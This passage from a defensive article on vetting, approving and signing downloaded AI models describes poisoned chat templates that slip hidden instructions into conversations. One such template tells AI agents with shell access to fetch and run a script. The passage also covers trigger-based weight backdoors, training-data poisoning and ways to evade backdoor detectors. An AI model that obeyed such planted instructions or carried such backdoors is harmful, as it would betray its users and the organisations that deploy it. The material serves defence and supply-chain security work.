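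Five hours later the same account, under a new name, published a second model that contained no weights. Its configuration file directed the loading library to the attacker's Python code, which would run if the user had allowed custom code. The model had no pickle file to scan, and Hugging Face displayed no warning. The hub disabled all 13 of the account's repositories that day, and JFrog found no sign of a real victim.

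Default settings would have stopped most of this. ThreatRoundup notes that PyTorch's restricted loader blocks the pickle files in the first model, and that the Python code in both models runs only if the user allows it. The first model also had a chat template that tried to run commands on the host. Hugging Face's Transformers library runs templates in a sandbox that blocks such commands, but some model servers don't. A registry can therefore prevent much of this by refusing any model that needs custom code until somebody has read that code.

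The stolen data left through Hugging Face's ordinary upload service. A quarantine machine that is allowed to fetch models from the hub could leak data the same way, so it should be able to download from the hub but not upload to it. It should also hold no valuable passwords.

Loading libraries can also have flaws. In 2026, new flaws appeared in two Hugging Face libraries, Transformers in June and Diffusers (for image-generating models) in July. Attackers have also tampered with a library directly. Nguyen and colleagues describe an attack on Ultralytics' YOLO software in which the code for downloading and loading models ran cryptocurrency-mining malware. Scanning the model would not have caught the malicious code, which was in the library. PickleBall and DITTO both assume that the loading library is trustworthy, so anyone running a registry that uses either one also needs to keep its libraries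 patched and check where they came from.

### Poisoned chat templates

The chat template is harder to check than custom code because nearly every conversational model needs one and it runs as part of normal use. Pillar Security's *LLM Backdoors at the Inference Level* described in July 2025 how an attacker can add hidden instructions to the template of a legitimate GGUF model and redistribute the file. The user never sees the added text, but the model processes it as part of the conversation.

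*From Discovery to Large-Scale Validation* (Fogel, 2026) reports a larger follow-up that tested such templates on 18 models and four inference engines, the programs that run a model and produce its answers. The attacker does not need to help train the model or find a flaw in the engine. A template can also stay dormant until the user types a particular phrase, so the model behaves normally in most tests. Filters that examine the user's message do not catch the hidden instruction, because the template adds it afterwards. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reports that the same research showed that a template can redirect an AI agent's tool use.

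Malware scanners search for malicious programs. Promptfoo, which makes tools for testing AI systems, points out that a poisoned template contains none and is valid template code. Rules and conditions are normal in templates, particularly those that handle tools, so a scanner cannot simply flag every condition.

An easier option is for the registry to compare the template with the original developer's published version. If they are identical, nobody has tampered with the template since its release. If they differ, a person can read the differences, which are usually much shorter than the whole template. Some differences will be innocent, since people who repackage models may fix bugs. Reviewers should take the template from the file in quarantine, because Pillar Security warned that a repository can show a clean template online while containing a poisoned one.

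### The Malspark scan

On 26 November 2026, Düzgün, a security researcher who runs the Malspark project, scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five malicious models, all in GGUF format. The hub had 226,310 repositories with GGUF files (Faisal, *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan*, 2026). The scan read 572,184 chat templates without running them (ThreatRoundup, *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT*, 2026).

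One of the two accounts responsible, Mir2k, created 14 repositories on 22 November. Twelve were empty and were named after models that people expected to be released soon, presumably so that its owner could add files later. The other two offered "uncensored" versions of open models, which Mir2k uploaded on 22 and 24 November. Their chat templates were clean, but a Windows program was hidden in a part of the file that model software never reads.

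On 26 November Mir2k replaced both templates, and about nine hours later replaced them again. The new templates contained an instruction for the model to begin every answer with a command. Loading the model did not start the hidden program, but if the user copied and ran the command, it extracted and started the program. The program could steal browser passwords, target cryptocurrency wallets, record the screen and webcam, and mine cryptocurrency when the computer was idle.

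The second account, timdedid, published three identical copies of a small model on 21 and 22 November and aimed them at people working in security. When a user's message contained a common phrase, the template added a false system instruction for any AI agent with command-line access to download and run a script. Düzgün could not recover the script, so what it did is not publicly known.

According to Faisal, people had downloaded the five models 2,428 times by 27 November and 2,807 times by the next day. Hugging Face then disabled all five repositories. The number of infected computers is unknown. The download count is not a count of victims, though Düzgün's headline uses that word, because one person can download a file several times and many people who downloaded the models will never have run the command.

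Antivirus programs and pickle scanners did not flag the live files. File size may be part of the reason. KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) points out that Hugging Face's virus scan covers only files under 2 gigabytes, according to the platform's documentation. One of the Mir2k models had nine billion parameters, which would take up about 4.5 gigabytes even at four bits per parameter.

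A scanner that understood the format could have found the hidden program on the first day. The header of a GGUF file specifies where the model's data ends, so a scanner only has to check whether the file continues beyond that point. Safetensors loaders automatically reject files with extra data at the end. However, a reviewer who read the template on 25 November would have found nothing wrong, because it did not yet contain the trigger. The registry would have imported the trigger if it then accepted the publisher's next version without a new review.

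Düzgün published the digests of the malicious files. Soon after, on 29 November, KIberblick compared them with the digest of a model in Ollama's public library and found an exact match, although the model had a different name there. A registry that records the digest of every file can search its own contents in the same way.

### False alarms when malicious models are rare

Five malicious repositories among 226,310 is about one in 45,000. At that rate, even an accurate scanner produces mostly false alarms. A scanner that caught every malicious repository and wrongly flagged 1% of the harmless ones would raise about 2,263 false alarms and five true ones, so only about one alarm in 450 would be real. If each alarm took an hour to investigate, checking them all would take one person more than a year. For half the alarms to be real, the scanner could wrongly flag only about one harmless repository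 in 45,000.

In general, if p is the share of models that are malicious, s is the share of those that the scanner flags, and f is the share of harmless models that it flags, then the share of alarms that are real is

p × s / (p × s + (1 − p) × f).

The share of alarms that are real is much higher in benchmarks than it would be in practice, because malicious models are more common in benchmarks. Qin and colleagues tested DITTO on a collection in which almost 9% of the models were malicious, and about 93% of its alarms were real. If only one model in a thousand were malicious and the error rates stayed the same, about 12% of its alarms would be real.

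A company can manage false alarms more easily than the hub, mostly because it handles far fewer models. If its teams request 500 models a year, a scanner that wrongly flags 1% will raise about five false alarms, and someone can investigate each one properly. At PickleScan's false-positive rate of 28.7%, the company would get about 143 if every request were for a pickle file. People would soon start approving flagged models without checking them, or avoid the registry.

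The value of p will also be different for a company, because nobody picks models at random. If a company's requests were a random sample of the hub's GGUF models on the day of the scan, it would meet a malicious one about once in 90 years. Most teams choose well-known models from established publishers, which lowers the risk. But attackers know this and try to get their models chosen by copying famous names, inflating download counts or offering variants that the original developer would not release.

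New models also seem to be much riskier than old ones. All five malicious models in the Malspark scan were less than a week old. Fogel and colleagues counted roughly 180,000 repositories with GGUF files in April, so if the two counts are comparable, the hub was gaining around 1,400 a week. Five malicious models in a week's uploads is about one in 300, compared with one in 45,000 overall. This is a very rough estimate from a single week, and the scan may have missed some malicious models.

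If it is roughly right, a waiting period is a protection that takes little effort. A registry that refused any version less than two weeks old would have kept out all five models, because Hugging Face had disabled them by then. It would also have kept out the ARTEX repositories and the fake OpenAI model. The waiting period has to restart whenever the publisher changes a file, or an attacker could do what Mir2k did over a longer period. The main drawback is that teams get new models late, so a company might exempt developers whose identity it has confirmed.

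### Removing hidden content without detecting it

A registry can avoid many false alarms by treating every model as potentially malicious. It rebuilds every file in a form that cannot contain dangerous content, so it doesn't have to decide which files are dangerous.

For a pickle file, the registry converts the weights to safetensors, which leaves any instructions behind. Since conversion usually involves loading the pickle, the registry should use the restricted loader on a disposable machine. Some models are hard to convert. A YOLO file, for example, contains whole Python objects as well as weights, so an engineer may have to rebuild the model around the converted weights. It is sensible to check the conversion by running the same inputs through both versions and comparing the outputs.

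GGUF files are easier to handle. Düzgün's tool gguf-radar copies the model into a clean file, leaving out hidden data without changing the weights. KIberblick wrote about the tool only days after its release and had not tested it. The site advised readers to inspect the code first and preferably run the tool in isolation. The method is simple enough that other tools could use it too.

The registry can also supply its own chat template. ThreatRoundup recommends giving the model software a reviewed template in a separate file, so that the software ignores the one inside the model. The model's answers may get worse if the reviewed template doesn't match the format used in training, so the original developer's template is the natural choice. A company that runs 30 models from five families may need to review only a few templates.

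Rebuilding the files would have disarmed both attacks in the Malspark scan even if nobody had noticed them. It would have removed Mir2k's hidden program and replaced the instructions from both accounts with a reviewed template. The models could still have been unsafe, because somebody who hides malware in a file may also have altered the weights, and a backdoor in the weights survives any conversion that leaves the numbers unchanged. It is therefore worth scanning the original first and rejecting the model, rather than rebuilding it, if the scan finds malware.

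Rebuilding also changes the file's digest, so the original publisher's signature no longer matches and the registry has to check it before rebuilding. This is a minor drawback for most companies, because a conversion script runs unattended and needs attention only when a model fails to convert, whereas every false alarm takes up someone's time. Scanning is then needed mainly for models that require custom code and pickle files that cannot be converted, and a company may get few enough of those for someone to read each one.

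## Testing behaviour and deciding to approve

An approved model can still be dangerous, because "approved" often covers three separate claims: the model is safe to load, it behaves as expected, and it is fit for a stated use. Scanning and rebuilding the files supports only the first claim. A model may load safely and then write insecure code whenever a request contains a certain phrase. It may also behave as its developer intended but be unfit for the stated use, perhaps because its licence forbids commercial use or because nobody has tested it in the customers' language.

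Confirming where a model came from does not establish how it will behave in a particular deployment either, a gap Tanveer (2026) describes in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*.

### Why backdoors pass scans and ordinary tests

A file scanner looks for code or data that should not be there, so it misses a backdoor in the weights, which changes only some of the numbers and leaves the tensors and their shapes the same. Scanning for specific values would not help, because a value that is harmless in one model can be part of a backdoor in another.

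In *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, Bulut (2026) points out that a test finds a backdoor only if its input contains the trigger, which is why ordinary tests miss backdoors. Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and Google's Gemma 3 has 262,144 of them. An attacker could choose from about 69 billion two-token triggers. At a thousand tests a second, trying them all would take about two years, and trying every three-token trigger would take more than half a million years.

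Benchmark scores reveal little about whether a model has a backdoor. For *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. The models' average scores on four common benchmarks stayed within roughly 2.5% of those of matching models trained without the poisoned examples. Scores on the one benchmark that measures truthfulness changed by up to 10% for some backdoors. A reviewer could notice that change by comparing the model with its clean version, but people reviewing downloaded models rarely have one.

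In *Lazare, veni foras*, Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors in finished models by editing a few neurons. One model completed 41 of 88 command-line tasks before the edit and 37 afterwards. A reviewer who saw only the second score would have no reason to suspect a backdoor.

Planting a backdoor during training can take very little poisoned data. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) tested this on models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Adding 250 malicious documents to the training text reliably backdoored models of every size, although 100 were not enough. For the largest model, 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training tokens. The backdoor was crude and only made the model useless when the trigger appeared, so the number may not hold for subtler behaviour. Even so, an attacker could put a few hundred documents on the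 web, and a reputable developer could collect them without noticing.

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) reports that, after the usual later stages of training, backdoored models never produced the attacker's output in the main test on ordinary prompts. They were also as capable as clean models.

### Searching without knowing the trigger

In February 2026 Microsoft announced a scanner for backdoored language models that works without prior knowledge of the trigger or the hidden behaviour. Language models memorise parts of their training data, and backdoored models memorise the poisoned examples especially strongly. The scanner gives the model the formatting markers from its chat template without a question, and the model often responds with fragments of its training data. The scanner then tests phrases from these fragments as possible triggers.

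When a prompt contains a real trigger, the model processes the trigger almost independently of the rest of the prompt, and its output becomes unusually predictable. The scanner ranks the candidate phrases by these two signs. It doesn't need the exact trigger, because Microsoft found that part of one is often enough to activate the backdoor.

According to AI News (2026), the scanner detected 36 of 41 models that had learned to give a fixed response to a trigger, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It also reconstructed working triggers for most of six other models that inserted vulnerabilities into code. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. Thirteen clean models is a small sample, since a scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would still raise no false alarms on 13 of them about one time in twenty.

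Microsoft says the scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same response, and it may miss other kinds of backdoor. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) adds that an attacker could train a model not to react to inputs that nearly match the trigger, which would make the trigger harder to reconstruct.

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes an outside check of the idea that backdoored models leak their poisoned data. The tested model had a backdoor that responded to obsessive talk about a fictional franchise. Of 512 texts it generated without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor. This is not quite a fair test of Microsoft's scanner, which is meant for fixed phrases and has further steps, but attackers can choose a theme instead of a phrase.

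A cruder method is to try many possible triggers and count how often the model misbehaves. Hughes and colleagues did this with about 24,000 random tokens plus the real trigger, which ranked first in 14 of 28 cases. A real reviewer would have a harder task, because they could not be sure of including the trigger and might not know which misbehaviour to look for. In some of the failures, the model misbehaved in response to so many of the random tokens that the real trigger did not stand out. An organisation would probably not want to approve such a model.

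Other researchers look for traces in the weights. Zeng and colleagues' detector looks for neurons in the model's last layer with unusually large, small or closely aligned weights. Bulut's method is for fine-tuned models and requires a trusted copy of the base model. A script works out which words the fine-tuning affected most and lists them on one page. A language model then reads the page, along with a short brief on the intended changes, and looks for any other changes that affect security.

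| Detector | What it needs besides the model | Backdoored models detected | Clean models flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's scanner, fixed responses | Nothing | 36 of 41 | 0 of 13 |
| Zeng and colleagues' detector | Edited and clean models to learn from | 32 of 35 | 3 of 31 |
| Bulut's weight summary | The base model and some clean fine-tuned versions | 40 of 47 | 7 of 320 |

These rates are not comparable, because each comes from different models and backdoors. They are also probably optimistic, since the researchers mostly tested each detector on the kind of backdoor they had designed it for. Bulut's main test used a very small model, with 270 million parameters. Bulut's method missed all 12 backdoors that changed a single character of a web address, and all 48 in LoRA adapters, which are small sets of extra weights added to a model.

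There is also little evidence on how detectors perform against attackers who know which one they face. The method in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) identified part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors tested in two small models, but attacks designed to evade it succeeded.

General-purpose AI models cannot yet inspect other models reliably. Zeng and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5.5 up to two hours to inspect each of 114 edited models, and it judged 47 clean. GPT-6 Astra caught more of the edits but gave no verdict on 102 of 103 clean models, which would leave a registry's staff with nearly all the work.

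If one in 1,000 requested models had a backdoor of the kind Zeng and colleagues studied, then at their detector's error rates, only about one in 100 alarms would be correct. A model that passed would have about a one in 10,000 chance of containing such a backdoor, down from one in 1,000. This reduction applies only to backdoors made in the same way.

For fine-tuned models, a simple comparison may work better than any of this. Bulut also ran the base model and the fine-tuned version on the same six tasks and listed the words that fine-tuning had made more likely. From this list, the language model flagged 46 of the 47 backdoored models and 41 of the 48 adapters, even though nobody had supplied the trigger. Presumably the poisoned training had made the attacker's words slightly more likely in general. A registry that already holds the base model could run this check with little extra effort.

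### What a test can establish

Tests before approval can measure how well a model performs, which requests it refuses and whether it has known faults. These results apply to the inputs tested. If 3,000 prompts that resemble real requests produce no dangerous answer, the rate of dangerous answers to such requests is probably below one in 1,000. But an attacker who knows a backdoor's trigger can send it on purpose, so the rate on ordinary requests cannot be used to estimate the rate under attack. No current test can prove that a model has no backdoor. Zeng and colleagues advise companies to "treat audits as evidence, not guarantees".

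Testing a model on the organisation's own tasks helps because the publisher may have trained it on public benchmarks. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends repeating performance tests throughout a model's life. It also warns that comparing results with a reference dataset is pointless if somebody has tampered with that dataset.

Since a backdoor may survive all of this, the approver should ask what a backdoored model could do in the proposed application. A model that drafts text for an editor can do much less harm than one that runs commands on a machine where passwords are stored. Zeng and colleagues recommend giving a model access to credentials and production systems only if it needs them, logging what it does, and requiring a person to approve consequential actions. An approver can make any of these measures a condition of use.

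### The criteria for approval

| Criterion | What the reviewer needs to know | A reasonable response to a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Publisher | Who controls the account | Find the genuine source or reject the model |
| Licence | Whether it permits the intended use | Ask a lawyer or choose another model |
| Provenance record | Which base model and data the model came from, and who changed it | Treat the model as anonymous |
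| Format | Whether the files can run code | Convert them in quarantine |
| Scan result | Whether the files contain malicious code or hidden content | Reject the model |
| Behaviour tests | How the model performs on the organisation's tasks | Narrow the use or choose another model |
| Intended use | What the model will read, produce and control | Restrict its permissions |

Opinions differ on how strict to be about provenance, the record of where a model came from. *Gate Model Adoption on a Pull Request*, documentation from the security vendor AccuKnox, treats a dangerous file as grounds for blocking a model but leaves a missing licence or model card to the adopting company's judgement. *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (2025), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI, is stricter and recommends policies that prevent the deployment of any model without proper provenance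 documentation. Its reasons are that, without these records, corrupted models can reach production unnoticed and incidents take longer to investigate.

How many models this rule would exclude depends on what counts as proper documentation. The Coalition for Secure AI describes a training-data manifest that lists the exact version of each source, checksums and every processing step. Few developers of open models publish this much, so a company that insisted on it would have to turn down most requests. A more practical minimum is an identified publisher, a named base model, an account of what the publisher changed, and a digest of every file. This would still exclude anonymous variants. The company also needs some independent evidence that the record is accurate, since the Coalition for Secure AI warns that attackers may falsify provenance to hide what they have done.

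Licences need a similar check, because the licence on a model card is only the publisher's statement. Some licences forbid commercial use or particular purposes. The maker of a fine-tuned model normally has to respect the base model's licence but may have labelled the new version with a more permissive one, so the reviewer should read both. The reviewer also has to know the intended use, because a licence that is fine for an internal experiment may be unsuitable for a product the company sells.

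Software can do part of this work. Cloudsmith's *Extend EPM policies to Hugging Face artifacts* shows how customers can write approval rules as code, including one that blocks any model whose card names a prohibited training dataset. Such a rule treats every request alike and logs its decisions, but it misses models whose publishers left the dataset off the card.

### Who decides, and what they record

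Vendors differ on where approval happens. *Securely Introducing Open Source Models into Your Organization* (Pearcy, 2025) describes a workflow for HiddenLayer's scanner in which a data scientist fills in a request form and the scan starts automatically. If the model passes, the system stores it for use, and people review only the models that the scanner flags. Pearcy says this ensures that only "verified, threat-free models" get in, but that is a vendor's claim and goes well beyond what a file scan can show. Nobody in this workflow has to consider how the model behaves or whether it suits the purpose.

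AccuKnox requires a person to approve every model. A developer proposes the model in a pull request, the standard way of submitting a change to shared code for review. The scan report appears beside the request, and the model enters the registry only after somebody approves it by merging the request. AccuKnox acknowledges that its scan does not test behaviour and that customers have to enforce the merge rule themselves. Its sample request has fields for the model's name, link and provider. A company would need to add fields for the exact version, which AccuKnox recommends, and the intended use.

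*Deploying Third-party models securely with the Databricks Data + AI Platform*, a Databricks article by Pamulapati, Wells and colleagues, spreads the approval decision over several stages. It recommends scanning a model when it is downloaded, whenever there is a new version, and again before production. Access controls limit who may bring in, deploy and run third-party models. With stages like these, an organisation can let a team experiment with a model while the longer tests continue. The article's automatic scan triggers do not work for models in Unity Catalog, the registry it recommends, so customers need another way to start those scans.

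These are all vendors' accounts of how their own products should work, without measurements of how well they do. The products also leave open who should have the authority to approve a model. According to JFrog's *Discover and Allow Models*, only administrators can allow a model in its catalogue, and they do so for one project at a time. Approving by project is sensible because a model's fitness depends on its use, but an administrator may know little about the application. It seems better for a security reviewer to decide whether the model is safe to load, and for the application's owner to decide whether it performs well enough. One named person who did not make the request can then take responsibility for the whole decision.

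The record should let somebody who was not involved reconstruct the decision. It should include the digest of every file, the source and exact version, the publisher's identity and how the reviewer confirmed it, the licence, the scan and test results with tool versions, the permitted uses, any conditions, the approver's name and the date. Pearcy's workflow also keeps a trail of rejected models, which is useful because another team will often ask for the same model a few months later. When the organisation signs the approved copy, the signature can refer to the record.

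Bulut's experiments illustrate why the brief should include the purpose. The backdoors sent web requests to a different host from the one in the task. The language model flagged 40 of the 47 models, but only 1 when the brief said that the company had asked for this change. The same change in a model's weights can be an attack or a feature, and only a written account of what somebody asked for can show which it is.

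When a team needs a model that fails a criterion, the record should state which criterion the approver waived, what protection replaces it, who accepted the risk and when the exception ends. For instance, a model of unknown origin might run for a month on an isolated machine with no confidential data.

Ordinary approvals should expire as well, mainly because detection improves. Anyone who approved a model in January 2026 did so before Microsoft announced its backdoor scanner. A yearly review would be reasonable for most models, with more frequent reviews for those that control other systems. When an approval lapses, the registry could block new deployments and give existing ones a deadline, so that a missed review does not immediately shut down a working service.

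AccuKnox tells customers to open a new pull request whenever the publisher releases a new version. The repeat review can be quicker because the model's purpose is usually the same and the tests already exist. The reviewer still has to scan the new files, confirm that the publisher and licence have not changed, and compare the two versions' answers.

### Two requests

Suppose a company receives two requests. One team wants a small embedding model from a well-known developer to improve search across internal documents. An embedding model converts each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The model's files are in safetensors format, need no custom code and have a licence that permits commercial use. The reviewer reaches the developer's account from the developer's official website, and the scan finds no problems.

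This model produces only numbers, so it cannot write commands or give bad advice. However, the Coalition for Secure AI notes that a poisoned embedding model could make a search return wrong or harmful information for particular queries. The team tests the model on 200 real searches for which it knows the right documents and compares the results with those of the current system. If the model's results are good, the reviewer can approve it for internal search the same day.

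The other request is for an "uncensored" variant of a 70-billion-parameter model. Its publisher has removed the training that made the original refuse harmful requests. The security team wants to use it to write realistic phishing emails for staff training, which is a legitimate purpose. An anonymous account uploaded the model last week as a GGUF file, with no description of how it was made.

The reviewer can rebuild the file and replace the chat template, which should make it safe to load, but the model's behaviour is harder to judge. *Has This Checkpoint Been Abliterated?* (Hurtado, 2026) tests a method for detecting removed refusals. The method caught 53 of 57 such variants, but it wrongly flagged about 11% of ordinary modified models from families it had not seen during calibration. It would be useful if a publisher had removed the refusals without saying so. Here the label already shows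 that they were removed, but the reviewer still doesn't know what else the publisher changed.

The reviewer could compare the variant with the original model, ideally compressed in the same way so that compression does not hide other differences. The original must come from its developer, not from a link on the variant's page, because Hurtado showed that an attacker could defeat the detection method by naming an already altered model as the base. Even if the comparison found nothing suspicious, considerable doubt would remain about a 70-billion-parameter model from an unknown source.

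The reviewer should probably refuse the request and suggest the original model, which may write training emails if the team explains the purpose. If that fails, the reviewer could look for a similar variant from an identified publisher. An exception might be acceptable if the model ran on an isolated machine, had no access to tools or passwords, and produced only emails that a team member read before use. The reviewer should not approve the model as a general company assistant.

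### Delay and fast lanes

The main objection to this checking is that people who are tired of waiting will get their models elsewhere, so a slower review can make an organisation less safe even if it catches more of the harmful models it examines. In the invented example from the start, the registry covered 90% of harmful deployments, stopped 60% of those and prevented about seven a year. Suppose a longer review raised the 60% to 70%, but enough teams bypassed the registry that coverage fell to 60%. The registry would then prevent only six a year. The longer review would be worthwhile only if coverage stayed above 72%.

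There seem to be no published measurements of how long companies take to approve downloaded models, or how often staff bypass the process. The nearest evidence is about AI tools in general. In a survey for *The 2026 state of enterprise AI governance* by Merge, a software vendor with an interest in the result, 28% of employees said they skipped asking for permission because IT approval was so slow. Fortune (2026) cites an MIT study in which employees at more than 90% of companies used personal chatbot accounts for work, often without approval, while only 40% of the companies had official subscriptions. These numbers show that many people will ignore a rule that gets in the way of their work, but they may overstate the problem for registries, because opening a chatbot account is much easier than running a downloaded model on a company server.

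Figures on approval times are just as indirect. According to stateofai.pages.dev, an MIT case study of one financial company found that low-risk AI projects had waited six months for approval. After the company sorted projects by risk, it made decisions 50% faster. A survey by ModelOp, which sells AI governance software, found that 60% of projects using AI agents reached production within three months, while riskier ones typically took six to twelve. ModelOp's figures cover the whole project, so they do not show how much of the delay came from approval.

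The usual remedy is a fast lane for low-risk requests. A model could qualify if it comes from a publisher whose identity the registry has confirmed, uses a safe format, needs no custom code, has a licence on an agreed list, and will not control other systems or handle sensitive data. Automatic checks could then approve it within hours under a rule that a responsible person wrote. The embedding model would qualify easily, and reviewers would have more time for requests like the uncensored variant.

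A fast lane for trusted publishers should save human effort without dropping the automatic checks, because attackers will try to use it. In Cloudsmith's sample rules, however, the rule for trusted publishers runs first and ends the process, so a model from a listed publisher skips the rules on file formats and security scans. If an attacker took over that publisher's account, the registry would accept a malicious file even if Hugging Face had flagged it. A company can easily avoid this by running the file checks first and using the publisher's reputation to shorten only the manual review.

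The fast lane also depends on the intended use staying the same. A team may get quick approval for a model that summarises reports and later connect it to a tool that sends emails or runs code. The files have not changed, so another scan would find nothing new, but the model can now do much more damage. The team should then have to make a new request.

Registry staff could also import popular models from established developers soon after release and test them during the two-week waiting period, so that they are ready when teams ask for them. Teams would then often get a model faster from the registry than from the hub, and would have little reason to bypass the registry.

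## Signing an approved model and publishing it internally

An approval applies to one exact set of files, and months may pass before a team deploys them. Somebody could replace a file in the meantime, by accident or on purpose. If the organisation signs the approved copy, any server can confirm that it has received the same files without trusting the storage or network that delivered them.

### How a signed manifest works

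A model usually consists of several files, so the signer first makes a manifest, which is a list of each file's path and digest. Write p₁, …, pₙ for the paths of n files and b₁, …, bₙ for their contents, and let H be a digest function such as SHA-256. The manifest, in a fixed order, is

M = [(p₁, H(b₁)), …, (pₙ, H(bₙ))].

The signer signs the manifest M with a private key, then stores the manifest and signature together in a small file beside the model. The manifest's digest, R = H(M), can identify the whole model in other records.

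A server that receives the model makes two checks before loading it. It uses the signer's public key to confirm that the signature matches M, then recomputes the digest of every file and compares the results with the list. Suppose a model has three files, and somebody has added a line to its chat template since the approval. (The digests here are invented and shortened.)

| File | Digest in the signed manifest | Digest the server computes |
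|---|---|---|
| model.safetensors | 4f9a… | 4f9a… |
| config.json | b107… | b107… |
| chat_template.jinja | 92c3… | e05d… |

Verification fails because the last row does not match. An attacker could put the template's new digest into the manifest so that all three rows matched, but then the signature would no longer match the manifest, and making a new signature would require the private key.

Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) shows that deleting the configuration file from one of IBM's signed Granite models makes verification fail. An extra file should also make it fail, because a program might load an unlisted pickle file that someone placed beside the approved weights.

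Red Hat points out that if an organisation signs each file separately, people could mix signed files from different versions. Every file would pass verification, even if nobody had tested the combination. Signing only the weights is worse, because it leaves the templates and metadata unsigned. Teams often do this, and *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack that uses those unsigned parts. Signing the whole bundle and verifying it when the model runs would prevent the attack, but publishers on open hubs rarely do this.

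Verifying a model can add almost no time if the server computes digests during the download. In *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*, Kliukovkin (2026) measured a 140-gigabyte download, about the size of a 70-billion-parameter model, which took 37 minutes. Computing digests during the download added less than 0.1% to that time, compared with 53% when the server computed them afterwards and had to read everything from disk again.

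### Software and keys for signing

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, provides free software for signing models of any size and format. In April, Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025) announced the first stable version in *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*, after engineers from Google, NVIDIA and HiddenLayer had worked on it for about a year. In June, Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025) published a standard format for the signature file in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*. The format lets one company's tools check signatures made with another's.

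The signer must also choose what kind of key to use. An organisation can hold its own private key, ideally in a hardware device that never reveals it, which *model-signing 1.1.1* supports. This is simple and works without an internet connection. But the key may stay in use for years, and anyone who steals it can sign models until somebody notices.

Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes how this open-source signing service avoids long-lived keys. A person logs in to an existing account to prove their identity, or an automated job authenticates with its own identity. Sigstore then issues a certificate that ties this identity to a temporary key and is valid just long enough to sign one model. A public, append-only log records the signature and certificate. Anyone can verify the signature later because the log shows that it was made while the certificate was valid.

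Google recommends Sigstore as the default, partly because outsiders can audit its log. If a dishonest employee signs a model in the company's name, the log records it, but this only helps if the company monitors the log. Sigstore can also have flaws. The security company Chainguard found one, described in *No, not RSA-2048*, that let an attacker turn a single stolen login token into permanent signing access.

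The public log is most useful to publishers, because their users are strangers who need some way to check a signature. It is less useful for an internal registry, since only the organisation's own servers verify its approvals, and a public entry would reveal who signed something and when. For internal approvals, the organisation's own key or a private Sigstore service is probably better.

### How many publishers sign

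*Position: Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* (Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues, 2025) makes the main argument for signing by publishers. It argues that attackers are already exploiting the open hubs and that nobody can prevent all of it. For example, researchers have found 1,681 leaked Hugging Face access tokens, which an attacker could use to upload malicious models under trusted publishers' names. The paper therefore proposes that publishers sign every release through Sigstore and watch the public log for signatures they did not make, so that tampering can be detected.

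Even very large models can be signed in a practical amount of time. On a powerful server, computing the digests for the largest version of Llama 3.1, with about 2.3 terabytes of files, took 32 minutes, and signing added less than a second. An ordinary 8-billion-parameter model took under two seconds in all. These short times don't give publishers a reason to start signing, however.

Few publishers have started signing their models. Hugging Face has long let them sign individual changes with their own keys, but Meiklejohn and colleagues report that fewer than 2% of models on the hub used this. OpenSSF's newer method is "essentially unadopted on Hugging Face today", according to the page for *modelvet*, a small tool that checks for such signatures, but the page gives no count. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024), which compared Hugging Face with three software registries,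 found that people signed more when a registry required it, and signed more correctly when they had dedicated tools. Model publishers now have the tools, so signing may stay rare until the hubs require it.

NVIDIA is the main exception. According to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, it has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. A customer downloads the model, its signature and NVIDIA's public certificate, then checks the signature with OpenSSF's tool. NVIDIA distributes the certificate from its own website, so an attacker who controlled that site might replace both the certificate and the model. A registry can guard against this by keeping the certificate from its first import and investigating any later change.

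NVIDIA signs models just before publishing them, so the signature would not reveal tampering that happened after training but before signing. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), recommends also signing when training ends, because an insider could alter the model before publication.

A private registry therefore cannot require publishers' signatures without rejecting nearly everything its teams ask for. It should check a signature where there is one, and otherwise confirm the publisher's account and record the digests when it fetches the files.

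### What the two signatures mean

A model in the registry may carry signatures from both its publisher and its approver. The publisher's signature means that the publisher released these files, while the approver's means that the approver checked the model with this digest under a particular policy.

CoSAI expresses claims like the approver's in the general form "model X has property P, as attested by identity A". An approver might attest that model R passed the file scan and the search tests under version 4 of the company's policy, and that teams may use it for internal document search until November 2027. If the company later tightens its rules, it can use the policy version to list every model it approved under the old ones.

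Neither signature shows that the model is harmless. A publisher can sign a model without knowing that its training data contained a backdoor, and an approver can sign one whose backdoor the tests missed. *OpenSSF Model Signing for Safer AI Supply Chains* (Pearcy, 2025) cites as a warning the SolarWinds attack, in which backdoored software libraries went unnoticed for months, partly because they had a valid signature.

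The signing service should sign a model only if an approval is recorded for that exact digest. Some software registries sign whatever their users upload. Nesbitt (2026) explains in *Signing and Attestations Across Package Registries* that such a signature shows that nobody changed the file after the upload, but a release uploaded with a stolen token gets the same signature as a genuine one. A private registry would have this weakness if it automatically signed every model that entered it.

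### Linking a converted copy to the original

Converting or cleaning a file changes its digest, so the publisher's signature does not cover the result. The registry can sign the new copy, but that signature alone doesn't connect the copy to anything the publisher released.

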